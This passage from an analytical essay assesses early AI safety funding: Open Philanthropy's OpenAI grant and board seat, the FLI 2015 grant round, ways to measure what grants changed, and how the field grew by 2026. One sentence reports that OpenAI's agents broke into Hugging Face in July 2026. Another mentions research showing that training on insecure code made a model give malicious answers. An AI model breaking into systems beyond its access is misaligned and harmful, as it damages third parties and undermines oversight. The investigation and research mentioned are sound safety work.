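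The board seat created a further problem because Karnofsky would be overseeing safety work by his housemates, one of whom was about to become his brother-in-law. Open Philanthropy thought existing friendships would help the two organisations communicate, which was probably true, but a director also has to tell staff when their work is not good enough. Open Philanthropy could have sent a director with no personal ties to the laboratory and let Karnofsky advise informally.

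### What the seat and the safety team produced

Board discussions at OpenAI are confidential, and nobody has shown publicly that it would have made different choices without Karnofsky on the board. Supporters of the grant can point to commitments OpenAI made during his time there that a director worried about AI risk would have wanted. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. When it created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, it capped their profits and left the nonprofit's board in control.

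The safety team's record is easier to check. Its members helped develop the method of training AI on human comparisons, which they published with DeepMind in June 2017 and later applied to writing summaries. In 2018 they proposed training two AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge, on the theory that a person can spot a flaw once an opponent points it out. This work was influential and addressed a central problem, how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

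The grant deserves only limited credit for OpenAI's early safety research. Amodei and Christiano already worked at OpenAI, and the first paper appeared only three months after the grant. OpenAI had also asked for safety money, which suggests it wanted to do some of this work anyway. Still, the general support may have helped the team grow or strengthened its position within the laboratory.

### Did the money speed up AI?

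The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work, most of which aimed to make AI more capable. Its safety research also had this effect, because training language models on people's comparisons of their outputs made them better products. Amodei, who worked on safety, was also a senior author on the 2020 paper about GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

The grant was a significant sum for OpenAI at the time. OpenAI's nonprofit reported $51 million in expenses for 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was about a fifth of that, and the full $30 million would have covered about seven months of expenses at that rate. Elon Musk gave $38 million in OpenAI's first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on his lawsuit against the company, so Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly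 four-fifths the size of his contribution.

The grant equaled seven months of OpenAI's spending, but it probably sped up the work by much less than that. Without it, the backers who had pledged $1 billion might have paid more, or OpenAI might have turned to investors sooner and formed its for-profit company earlier. Still, there is little reason to assume that the grant had no effect. A laboratory with less money runs fewer large experiments, and OpenAI had to produce impressive results before investors would commit much larger sums.

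### The prestige OpenAI received

Hoffman (2017) raised a different objection in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a few weeks after the grant. Some people had called the seat a bargain because $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion OpenAI expected to have. Hoffman replied that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's public support. He worried that a year later, people deciding where to give money for AI safety would take the grant as an endorsement.

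As a reader pointed out under his post, Hoffman underestimated how much the money mattered, since a pledge of $1 billion is not the same as having $1 billion. Hoffman replied that if the grant did enlarge OpenAI, it was enlarging an organisation he thought increased the risk. So he objected to the grant whether or not the money mattered.

OpenAI may not have needed Open Philanthropy's endorsement to attract AI researchers in general, because it had famous founders and was already hiring the people it wanted. People who cared about AI risk were a smaller audience, but they paid more attention to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy believed that people would treat the size of a grant as a signal, and it had limited MIRI's 2016 grant partly so that the money would not look like a full endorsement. By the same reasoning, giving OpenAI 60 times as much was a very strong endorsement. Nobody has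 measured how many people took jobs at OpenAI because of that endorsement.

### Influence that ended early

Karnofsky was still on the board when OpenAI set up a for-profit company, which took over most of the laboratory's work. The nonprofit's reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, a third of one year's payment from Open Philanthropy. An accounting professor quoted by WTOP News warned that tax forms give a poor picture of OpenAI's activities, and they cannot be used to work out how much of the grant ended up supporting the company. Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund a nonprofit, but within two years it had a seat on the board of an organisation that also had to satisfy investors.

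Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, soon after the grant's three years were over. He and his sister founded Anthropic in 2021 with several other people from OpenAI, including Chris Olah, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Christiano left to start a research nonprofit. The grant had helped support OpenAI's safety team, and much of that team's leadership had now left. Those who left continued to work on safety, but Anthropic also became another company competing to build more capable systems.

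Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. By then he was married to Daniela Amodei, and 80,000 Hours later described her position as Anthropic's president as a source of conflicts of interest for him. The relationship, which Open Philanthropy had disclosed in 2017, therefore contributed to Open Philanthropy losing the board seat that had been its main reason for making the grant.

Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not keep him out. This matters to a funder that buys a board seat, because one director has much less power than the four who tried.

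A better agreement might have given Open Philanthropy the right to name a successor if its director had to leave, and tied the second and third payments to specific safety commitments. Open Philanthropy could also have reserved the right to stop paying if OpenAI changed its legal form. OpenAI might have refused some of these terms, but its answer would have helped show how much influence it was willing to give Open Philanthropy.

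### OpenAI in 2026

Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance. KTVU reported in May 2026 that the company was valued at $852 billion. That month, a federal jury sided with OpenAI against Musk, who had accused its leaders of abandoning the vision for a nonprofit they had shared with him, and the judge dismissed his claims.

Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, in which the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit received a 26 percent stake, and its board stayed in charge. A tax filing reported in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) valued the nonprofit's holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, including rights to further shares. The nonprofit now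 has far more to spend on safety than Open Philanthropy ever gave it, though it made only $7.6 million in grants of all kinds in 2024.

Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and serves on its safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behavior they can verify. His appointment suggests that OpenAI's board still sees some value in an informed critic. His estimates make it hard to argue that nine years of influence from inside OpenAI had solved the problem.

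Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also pays people to examine OpenAI from outside. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Open Philanthropy funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant. Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Outside investigators have no vote on what OpenAI does, but they can publish their findings, which directors usually can't do.

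### Karnofsky's verdict

In January 2023 Karnofsky defended the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it had set some important precedents and was probably more concerned about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's record, because much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions. The transcript of his overall judgment is garbled, but he seems to have ranked it among Open Philanthropy's better grants.

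Karnofsky gave this interview ten months before the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, and he was judging his own work as a director. His comparison with a hypothetical replacement is also hard to test. If OpenAI had grown more slowly, DeepMind might have faced less pressure to compete, and a similar company might not have taken OpenAI's place. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, so if he judges OpenAI again, he will be judging a competitor.

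In 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had changed anything specific at OpenAI, and to decide after three years whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing the risks. These were good questions, but its public account of the grant includes no answers. Confidentiality may prevent Open Philanthropy from describing particular board decisions, but it could publish its overall conclusion and say how confident it is.

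## Measuring what the grants changed

FLI counted its grantees' papers every year, and in April 2017, about 18 months after the projects began, Open Philanthropy published its opinion of them. This makes the FLI round a good example for anyone learning to assess a grant program, but neither the counts nor the opinion shows how much of the work depended on the money. To find that out, someone would have to study the applicants FLI turned down.

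### Counting papers and workshops

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* claims 43 "published, peer-reviewed papers" and 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy repeated both figures in its assessment. According to the institute's *2017 Annual Report*, grantees produced 33 academic papers and took part in 118 conferences and workshops in 2017.

The Future of Life Institute also put a list of 43 publications on its website, so anyone can check the claim about peer review.

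| Where the work appeared | Items |
|---|---|
| Conference proceedings or journals | 27 |
| Workshops | 7 |
| A symposium | 1 |
| Working papers, technical reports, preprints and items with no venue given | 8 |

Only the 27 items in the top row clearly fit the description. Workshops usually review papers lightly, and some of the preprints may have passed peer review elsewhere, so the true figure is probably a little higher. One item is a Reykjavik University technical report dated 2013, two years before the grants began. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) left it out of the list in its annual report, which has 42 entries. The institute's *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) had counted 45 publications.

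The annual report credits 41 of its 42 entries to 18 grantees. Five of them account for 20 entries, and MIRI's grant alone accounts for six. Half the grantees had nothing on the list at that stage, although the total of 43 papers from 37 grants averages about one each.

Adding the 33 papers FLI counted for 2017 to the earlier 43 would overstate the total. FLI's 2017 list has 43 entries, and FLI doesn't explain why it counted 33. The entries include an opinion article and five papers that were still unfinished or under review. Two entries were also on the previous year's list, including the Berkeley group's paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

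The workshop figure of 87 is an even weaker measure of what the grants changed. FLI's grants paid for 15 workshops and five university courses, but the figure also includes events where a grantee only took part. For instance, FLI's list of grantees' presentations includes Thomas Dietterich's talk on managing ecosystems with AI.

A funder can avoid most of these faults by asking grantees to include the grant number in every paper, then counting each paper once. Even then, a professor with four funders can report the same paper to all of them.

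### Open Philanthropy's verdict in 2017

Open Philanthropy tried to judge which projects were valuable and which of them depended on the competition. It described five groups.

| Group | Grants | Would the work have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | Not stated |
| Others promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself | 9 | Unlikely |
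| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| Training programs at the Center for Applied Rationality | 2 | Not stated |

These groups add up to 29 of the 37 grants, so Open Philanthropy left at least eight undescribed. The number is higher if the groups overlap, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether they do. For example, a strategy project run by someone in effective altruism could belong to two groups.

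The nine projects in the second row, about a quarter of the round, are the best evidence that the competition made a difference, because Open Philanthropy thought they were both promising and unlikely to have happened otherwise. If the four projects in the top row also needed FLI's money, the share rises to 35 percent. The 14 grants in the third and fourth rows may have changed much less, though a project that would have gone ahead anyway can still benefit from a grant, such as by starting sooner.

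Daniel Dewey, who made many of these judgments, had relatively low confidence in them because Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth. He had also helped FLI run the competition, so he was partly assessing his own work, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. Open Philanthropy did not name most of the projects, so readers can't compare the 2017 judgments with what those projects later produced.

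Open Philanthropy thought it probably would not have wanted to fund any of the six policy and strategy projects directly. That judgment may have been too harsh. If the Oxford–Cambridge center was one of the six, the group included the organisers of the workshop that led to the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

Open Philanthropy could have paid two researchers with no ties to FLI to read all 37 annual reports and grade them separately. At an hour per report, each would have needed about a week. The grades would still have been opinions, but readers could have seen how often the two graders agreed.

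### What the extra $1.186 million bought

Open Philanthropy also needed to know what its own $1.186 million had added. That sum averages roughly $148,000 for each of the eight or so projects that had been below the funding cutoff. After reading their first-year reports, Open Philanthropy thought six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

The simple figure of $148,000 is probably too low, because the panel might have funded some of the eight anyway by cutting other budgets, and some might have found another funder. The table uses invented numbers to show how much these possibilities could change the figure.

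| Assumption | Projects added | Cost per added project |
|---|---|---|
| All eight depended on Open Philanthropy | 8 | $148,000 |
| The panel would have funded three of them anyway | 5 | $237,000 |
| Each of the eight had a 40% chance of another funder | 4.8 on average | $247,000 |
| Both of the above | 3 on average | $395,000 |

In the last row, an added project costs more than two and a half times the simple figure. Some of the difference is still useful, because it lets other FLI teams keep their full budgets or leaves another funder with money to spend elsewhere. Musk's limit of $2 million a year works in the opposite direction, because outside money could release some of his.

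Open Philanthropy reported six successes among the eight projects near the bottom of the ranking but gave no matching figure for the other 29, so readers can't tell whether the marginal projects were worse than the rest. If the marginal projects were just as good, FLI could have spent more money well. The grantees also wrote the reports themselves, knowing that FLI used them to decide on the next year's payment.

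Open Philanthropy also hoped the competition would have broader benefits, such as prompting researchers in neighbouring fields to think about safety. It believed its money had probably added relatively little to these benefits, because FLI would have held the competition without it.

### Relabelling

A project may go well and still change nothing if the researcher has only relabelled existing work as safety research. Open Philanthropy had grown more worried about this by 2017. A researcher who relabels work may be sincere, since someone who has studied reliable software for ten years may believe that it will help make advanced AI safe.

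One paper credited to Stuart Russell's grant shows how hard such cases are to judge. It improved Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries out many possible sequences of actions. FLI wrote in its annual report that the improvement would let AI systems look further ahead when choosing what to do. That makes a system more capable, and FLI's call for proposals had excluded projects with that as their main aim. But the same grant also supported work on the cooperative game that Russell had promised in his proposal, so one paper isn't enough to judge whether a grant paid for relabelled work.

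A better test is to compare everything a researcher published in, say, the five years before and after the grant. If the researcher had mostly relabelled existing work, the introductions might begin to mention advanced AI while the methods, test data and measures of success stayed the same. By this test, Percy Liang's unanimous-prediction paper shows a real change, because it reused the geography questions from his earlier work but changed the measure of success.

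The test also needs a comparison group, because many AI researchers became more interested in safety after 2015. Suppose safety papers rise from 10 to 30 percent of the winners' output, and from 10 to 22 percent among similar applicants who got no grant. The grants can then explain only about 8 points of the winners' 20-point rise. FLI already had useful material for this test, since it had asked every finalist to explain how the project fitted into their current research.

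In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money it takes to change what scientists study. He used calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which typically set aside $2–3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children. To estimate the effect of winning, he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) explains that winners published more than losers, and that their papers moved closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

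Myers also looked at which scientists chose to apply. He inferred that a scientist would have to expect about $4 million to accept a 30 percent change in direction, which is more than the NIH awards through any common type of grant. An earlier abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a fairly small change required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. A grant's similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

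The average FLI project received about $145,000, less than 4% of Myers's $4 million. If his estimate applied to AI, FLI could hardly have expected its winners to abandon their existing subjects. It probably doesn't apply exactly, because a medical laboratory may have specialised equipment and staff, whereas a computer scientist can often start on a new problem with one student and the same computers. But many of FLI's winners chose safety problems close to their earlier work, which fits his general finding.

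This needn't make a targeted call a poor investment. Myers found that the extra cost may be more than offset because these calls attract more productive scientists. A funder can also gain a lot by paying a reliability researcher to do more of the same work, if that work is useful for safety, but it should not claim to have changed the researcher's direction. A funder that wants to change a researcher's direction could pay for that directly, for example by covering a professor's salary for six months to learn about safety, without requiring a paper. Myers knew of no grant whose only purpose was to let scientists refocus their laboratories.

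### A workshop, a federal call and a military program

Open Philanthropy thought the competition might also have influenced people who never received a grant. Such effects could matter more than the funded projects, but a funder can easily claim credit for events that merely happened afterwards. To show that the competition had influence, it needs evidence that the people involved were in contact, and some reason to think they would otherwise have acted differently.

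The best-supported example is "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop in New York on 23 June 2016 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Jacob Steinhardt organised it with Liang, Dietterich, two MIRI researchers and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. The participants discussed how to protect learning systems from attack and how to guarantee that their learned behaviour follows set rules. Open Philanthropy, which Steinhardt advised, wrote that its grant had supported the workshop and that the event seemed good for field-building. An organiser reported to FLI that a research community was "coalescing nicely around these questions".

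The money helped the workshop take place, but its effect on the participants is unknown. Several organisers already had FLI grants, so they did not need persuading to work on safety. FLI could have listed the participants who had never worked on safety and checked two years later whether any had published on it.

A list of names can also mislead, because workshops attract people who are already interested. In June 2016, MIRI co-hosted a series of talks and workshops that drew more than 50 people from 25 institutions, and FLI lists the series among the events its grants funded. David Krueger, the student who later helped interest Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in safety, took part in one of the workshops, but he may have gone because he already cared about the subject.

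The evidence is weaker for the National Science Foundation (NSF). Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF program director, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter from the Puerto Rico conference, and Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in an NSF call about intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves. Open Philanthropy was not sure whether the competition had played any part, though a short email to Munoz-Avila might have answered the question. The letter came before Musk's gift and did not depend on it, so the grants deserve little credit unless Munoz-Avila also had the competition in mind. FLI also claims that the White House cited its open letters in reports on AI, but those letters were not a result of the grants either.

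Open Philanthropy also suggested that DARPA's program on explainable AI might be related to the interest and press coverage around the competition, but it had no specific information about a connection. The armed forces have their own reasons to want AI systems that can explain their recommendations. Until someone finds a document or witness that supports a connection, funders should not credit the grants with this program.

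Open Philanthropy concluded from the NSF case that academics such as Russell may have more influence on federal calls for proposals than it had expected. Federal agencies spend far more on research than FLI could, so helping a respected professor advise them may be a cheap way to fund safety work. A funder could test this by comparing drafts of a call from before and after the professor's advice.

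### Comparing near-winners with near-losers

Most of these uncertainties come from not knowing what the winners would have done without a grant. Winners usually start with stronger records than refused applicants, the obvious comparison group. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* combined results from ten medical grant competitions. The figures below are average numbers of papers over similar periods before and after funding began.

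| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 15.0 | 17.6 | 2.6 |
| Rejected applicants | 11.3 | 12.9 | 1.6 |
| Difference | 3.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Winners published 3.7 more papers than rejected applicants before the grants and 4.7 more afterwards. The grants can therefore account for about one extra paper, and perhaps less, because a good panel may choose people whose output is already about to rise.

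*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) dealt with this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off for a Dutch early-career grant. A committee can tell an excellent proposal from a poor one, but it can hardly rank those near the cut-off, so luck largely decides which of them get funded. A later difference between the two groups therefore probably comes from the grant.

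According to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), applicants who narrowly won grants between 2000 and 2008 had a 50 percent greater chance of being a professor by early 2018 than those who narrowly lost. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that the narrow winners later received more than twice as much research funding, partly because the losers stopped competing. But a grant can help a career without leading to more research. In a British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, winners later received more research income but did not otherwise differ in academic output in the sample as a whole.

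A researcher with FLI's records could do a similar study:

1. Take the panel's ranking from June 2015 and select the ten finalists just above the cut-off and the ten just below it.
2. Collect everything they published in the five years before and after the decision.
3. Ask readers who don't know who won to identify the papers that address a problem in AI safety.
4. Ask the ten losers whether they carried out their projects anyway, and who paid.

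The last step would be the cheapest and most direct. If four of the ten rejected applicants had carried out their projects without FLI funding, then about 60 percent of grants near the cut-off probably funded projects that would not otherwise have happened. The figure might be lower for the top-ranked winners, who could have found other funders more easily.

The main weakness of such a study would be its small size. If six of ten winners and three of ten losers later published on safety, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 37 percent of the time. A convincing result would have to be something like nine winners against three losers. The researcher could enlarge the sample by adding FLI's second competition, or by studying the first-stage cut-off, which had many more people near it. But an invitation at that stage led to a grant only about half the time, so its effect would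 be harder to detect. Dario Amodei also successfully argued for ten proposals, which would complicate the analysis because those applicants advanced through his judgment as well as luck.

The comparison would also miss any effect the competition had on both winners and losers. All the finalists spent weeks writing about AI safety, which may have interested some losers in the subject. Other losers may have given up on it after being refused, as some of the Dutch losers gave up competing for grants, and this would make the winners look better even if the money had done little for them.

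Nobody outside FLI can do this study now, because FLI has published neither the panel's ranking nor the names of the finalists it rejected. It had promised applicants confidential peer review, and a public list of rejected applicants could embarrass researchers and discourage them from applying again. But a funder can share such records privately. Bol and colleagues used Dutch rankings that the applicants never saw, and the NIH helped Myers assemble data on its applicants. FLI could make a similar agreement with an independent researcher. Replacing names with codes would not hide the identities of 75 finalists in such a small field, so the researcher would have to publish only totals and averages.

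## Did the money build a lasting field?

Far more people work on AI safety in 2026 than in August 2018, when the last FLI projects from 2015 ended, but that growth alone doesn't show that the grants caused it. A lasting field needs people who stay when their grants end, institutions that survive, money from new sources, problems that researchers agree on, and newcomers who enter without the first funders' help. The early grants met some of these conditions much better than others.

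### Bioethics and cryonics

Open Philanthropy looked for lessons in the history of other young fields. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) looked most closely at bioethics. From the late 1960s through the 1970s, early funders of bioethics spent $10–20 million on research centers, workshops, visiting scholars and a journal. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 percent of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. From then on, medical schools had their own reasons to employ people who knew the subject, whatever the original funders did.

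If Muehlhauser's figure for bioethics is not adjusted for inflation, it would be worth very roughly $50–100 million in 2017 dollars. The FLI round and Open Philanthropy's main AI grants of 2016 and 2017 came to about $52 million, more than half of it for OpenAI. Early AI safety funding was therefore about the same size as the low end of the bioethics range.

Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them, did much worse. Philanthropists helped sustain it for decades, but it hardly grew. Muehlhauser thought its doubtful feasibility might fully explain this. He also noted that its advocates had sought publicity before they did much science, and had been dismissive of the scientists in the nearest established field. Those scientists then worked to keep them out of professional societies.

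A field can survive on donations for fifty years without becoming a normal part of science. AI safety faced a similar risk in 2015, when it had more press coverage than published research and MIRI's writing had irritated many AI researchers. FLI reduced the risk by giving grants to the heads of AI's professional associations, who were unlikely to organise against a subject they were funded to study.

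Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious methods of building a field, such as fellowships, conferences and centers, often work. This is only mildly encouraging, because he chose his cases partly for how well they were documented, and historians write more about fields that succeeded. He also found that fields differ hugely in how much of their growth comes from deliberate effort rather than outside events.

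### Who paid for safety research, 2014–2017

Seb Farquhar wrote the overview of spending that AI Impacts published in February 2017. He tried to count money in the year people did the work it funded. His table is in millions of dollars, and its 2017 column is a forecast.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
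| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach and rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |

The 2017 forecast leaves out rationality training, and its rows add up to slightly less than Farquhar's total.

He classed 21 of the FLI grants as technical. They paid for about $1.25 million, or 27 percent, of the $4.66 million the field spent on technical research in 2016. They paid for almost all of the technical research at universities. The only other academic program he counted was Stuart Russell's new center at Berkeley, which he credited with $50,000.

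Spending on technical AI safety research grew by about $3.7 million between 2014 and 2016. Companies were already the largest source of growth, accounting for 43 percent of the increase, followed by FLI's grants at 34 percent and MIRI's own budget at 22 percent. FLI's money still mattered a great deal in universities.

These shares depend on bold assumptions. Farquhar assumed that FLI's grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37 percent of their money in 2016. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, mostly on first payments to the 37 teams, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). Universities can take months to spend such payments, so assuming a delay is reasonable, but its length is a guess. FLI's share of technical spending would rise to 33 percent if grantees spent half their money in 2016, and fall to 20 percent if they spent a quarter.

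The company figures are even less certain. Farquhar estimated how many people worked on safety and multiplied that number by $300,000. He arrived at $450,000 for OpenAI in 2016 by assuming that Paul Christiano worked on safety full-time and Dario Amodei half-time. Christiano held an FLI grant and Amodei had reviewed FLI's proposals, so the "company" and "grant" parts of the table partly describe the same people. Farquhar also credited OpenAI with $150,000 of safety work in 2015, although it launched only that December.

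Farquhar wrote that more than 50 organisations had AI safety programs in 2016, but his data list 45 programs at 33 organisations, and 34 of those programs were FLI grants. Most of the field's apparent breadth in 2016 therefore came from FLI's grants. Farquhar warned that several academic grants would end in 2018 and that the field might then face a "funding cliff". FLI also funded the project behind his overview, though these figures do not favour it.

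### After the first grants ended

In its 2015 call, the Future of Life Institute expected later competitions to focus on the areas that proved most successful. It held only one more competition of this kind in the next three years, awarding about $2 million to ten projects on artificial general intelligence in 2018. Two of the ten project leaders, Owain Evans and Stanford's Stefano Ermon, had also won grants in 2015. The other eight had not received grants from the institute before.

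The money was good for finding new people but did little for those who already had grants. At least four of the 21 technical leaders, including Stuart Russell and Percy Liang, received more money from Open Philanthropy, one of the two original funders. Most of the others had to find support elsewhere or return to subjects that other agencies would fund. A funder that wants people to stay in a field should tell them before the grant ends whether they can apply for another.

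FLI could not easily make such promises because it depended on donations. In 2016 it planned a news operation, another AI conference and a campaign against investment in nuclear weapons, and Open Philanthropy gave it $100,000 towards its costs. Open Philanthropy's staff thought FLI could probably have raised the money anyway, mostly from donors with similar priorities, such as effective altruists. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI tokens that brought in hundreds of millions of dollars. FLI then started fellowships in his name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers working on existential risks from AI.

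Other new money also came from a small circle of donors. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists two new sources of grants in 2017: the Long-Term Future Fund, which collects donations from effective altruists, and a program at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the Berkeley program. He was not a new donor, since he had paid for the whole Puerto Rico conference in 2015. The timeline also mentions gifts to MIRI from people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency, a new but undependable source.

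Open Philanthropy held a more ambitious competition in 2021 for alignment research that used deep learning. It recommended $15,700,072 in total and names 23 recipients. If those 23 received all the money, they got about $683,000 each on average, almost five times the average for FLI's 2015 projects.

Michael Wellman of Michigan is the only 2015 grant leader among the 23. In 2015 he had studied whether trading algorithms could make financial markets unstable, and his new grant was for measuring and forecasting risks. Three others had entered the field with help from the early programs:

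- Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, developed the cooperative game and the off-switch game as Russell's student.
- David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had organised safety meetings in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory.
- Ruth Fong of Princeton was one of Open Philanthropy's first seven AI fellows.

Chelsea Finn had been Sergey Levine's student, and Tatsunori Hashimoto and He He had worked with Liang after their doctorates. That leaves 16 recipients with no such connection to the early grantees. The early grants had helped train almost a third of the group, a good return, but the competition also attracted people the first funders had never paid.

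Governments later funded the field too. In 2023, the United Kingdom set up an AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and the US National Science Foundation opened a program on safe learning systems. Open Philanthropy contributed to the American program, so that program still depended partly on a foundation. But a government institute with its own budget can carry on if a foundation stops funding the field, which most of the groups in Farquhar's table could not have done.

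AI companies don't report what they spend on safety, so it is hard to calculate a total for 2025 or 2026 comparable to Farquhar's. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited applications for about $40 million of technical safety research, six times what the field spent in 2016. FLI's $1.25 million is about 3 percent of the amount in that one call.

### Where the grantees went

Grants are more likely to build a field if the people they support stay in it. The table sorts 20 of the 21 leaders of technical FLI projects by their main direction over the following decade. It leaves out Benya Fallenstein, who led MIRI's project. A few of the others could fit in more than one row.

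| Main direction after 2015 | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Alignment or the risks of advanced AI | Paul Christiano, Owain Evans, Seth Herd, Ramana Kumar, Long Ouyang, Stuart Russell |
| Reliability, security or verification | Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang, André Platzer, Benjamin Rubinstein, Adrian Weller, Brian Ziebart |
| Mainly other subjects | Alex Aiken, Stefano Ermon, Fuxin Li, Francesca Rossi, Kaj Sotala, Bas Steunebrink, Manuela Veloso, Daniel Weld |

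Several of the researchers went to companies. Christiano and Ouyang joined OpenAI, and Kumar joined DeepMind's safety team. Rossi went to IBM, where she leads work on AI ethics, and Veloso went to JPMorgan to run AI research. Ermon stayed at Stanford, became known for work on image generation, and co-founded a company that builds language models.

Russell was the only professor among the six in the first row. The other five received a total of $512,112, about 15 percent of the money for the 21 technical projects. Most of the established professors continued with subjects they already knew. This fits Myers's finding that changing an established scientist's direction takes a great deal of money. A $100,000 grant can pay for most of a young researcher's year but may make little difference to a professor with a large laboratory. FLI would probably have kept more people in the field if it had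 spent more on early-career researchers.

FLI recommended $99,750 for Ouyang's project on program synthesizers that infer what a user means. Seven years later, he was the first author of OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. The grant did not produce the paper's method, which came from other work at OpenAI, but it had paid him to think about almost the same problem when few funders would have recognised it as safety research.

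Evans also moved from small models of human behavior to language models. He now leads Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley. In 2025 he and his colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Its evaluation team became METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In 2024 Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

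Jacob Steinhardt's FLI grant was for a summer school, not for research. He later became a professor at Berkeley and co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. One of his doctoral students was Dan Hendrycks, who never led an FLI grant but wrote two papers with Dietterich and held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. In 2022 Hendrycks helped found the Center for AI Safety, which published a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI in 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

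Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in the FLI round only as a reviewer. He, Christiano and Steinhardt were all advising Open Philanthropy by 2016, and they would very likely have stayed in the field without FLI. Their careers are better evidence that the funders found the right people early than that the money changed what those people did.

Meetings may have kept some less prominent people in the field. In June 2016, MIRI held a weekend workshop on how to specify what people want, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the events its grants funded. The 19 participants included Jan Leike, who later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic; Tom Everitt, who joined DeepMind's safety researchers; Krueger, who became a professor; and Evans. Many of the participants were already committed to the field, but meeting each other probably made it easier to find jobs and collaborators,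 which were scarce.

At the end of 2016 the field had about 25 full-time technical researchers. MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had three or four people on safety, and OpenAI and Google Brain had about one each. The money at universities would have paid for another 12, at roughly $100,000 a person. In 2025 Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy and other nontechnical work. At Farquhar's figure of $300,000 each, the technical researchers would cost about $180 million a year, and FLI's spending in 2016 would be less than 1 percent of that.

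The number of papers has also grown. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. Its definition of AI safety was much broader than Farquhar's, so most of the authors probably never considered themselves part of the community he described.

### Losing the first two institutes

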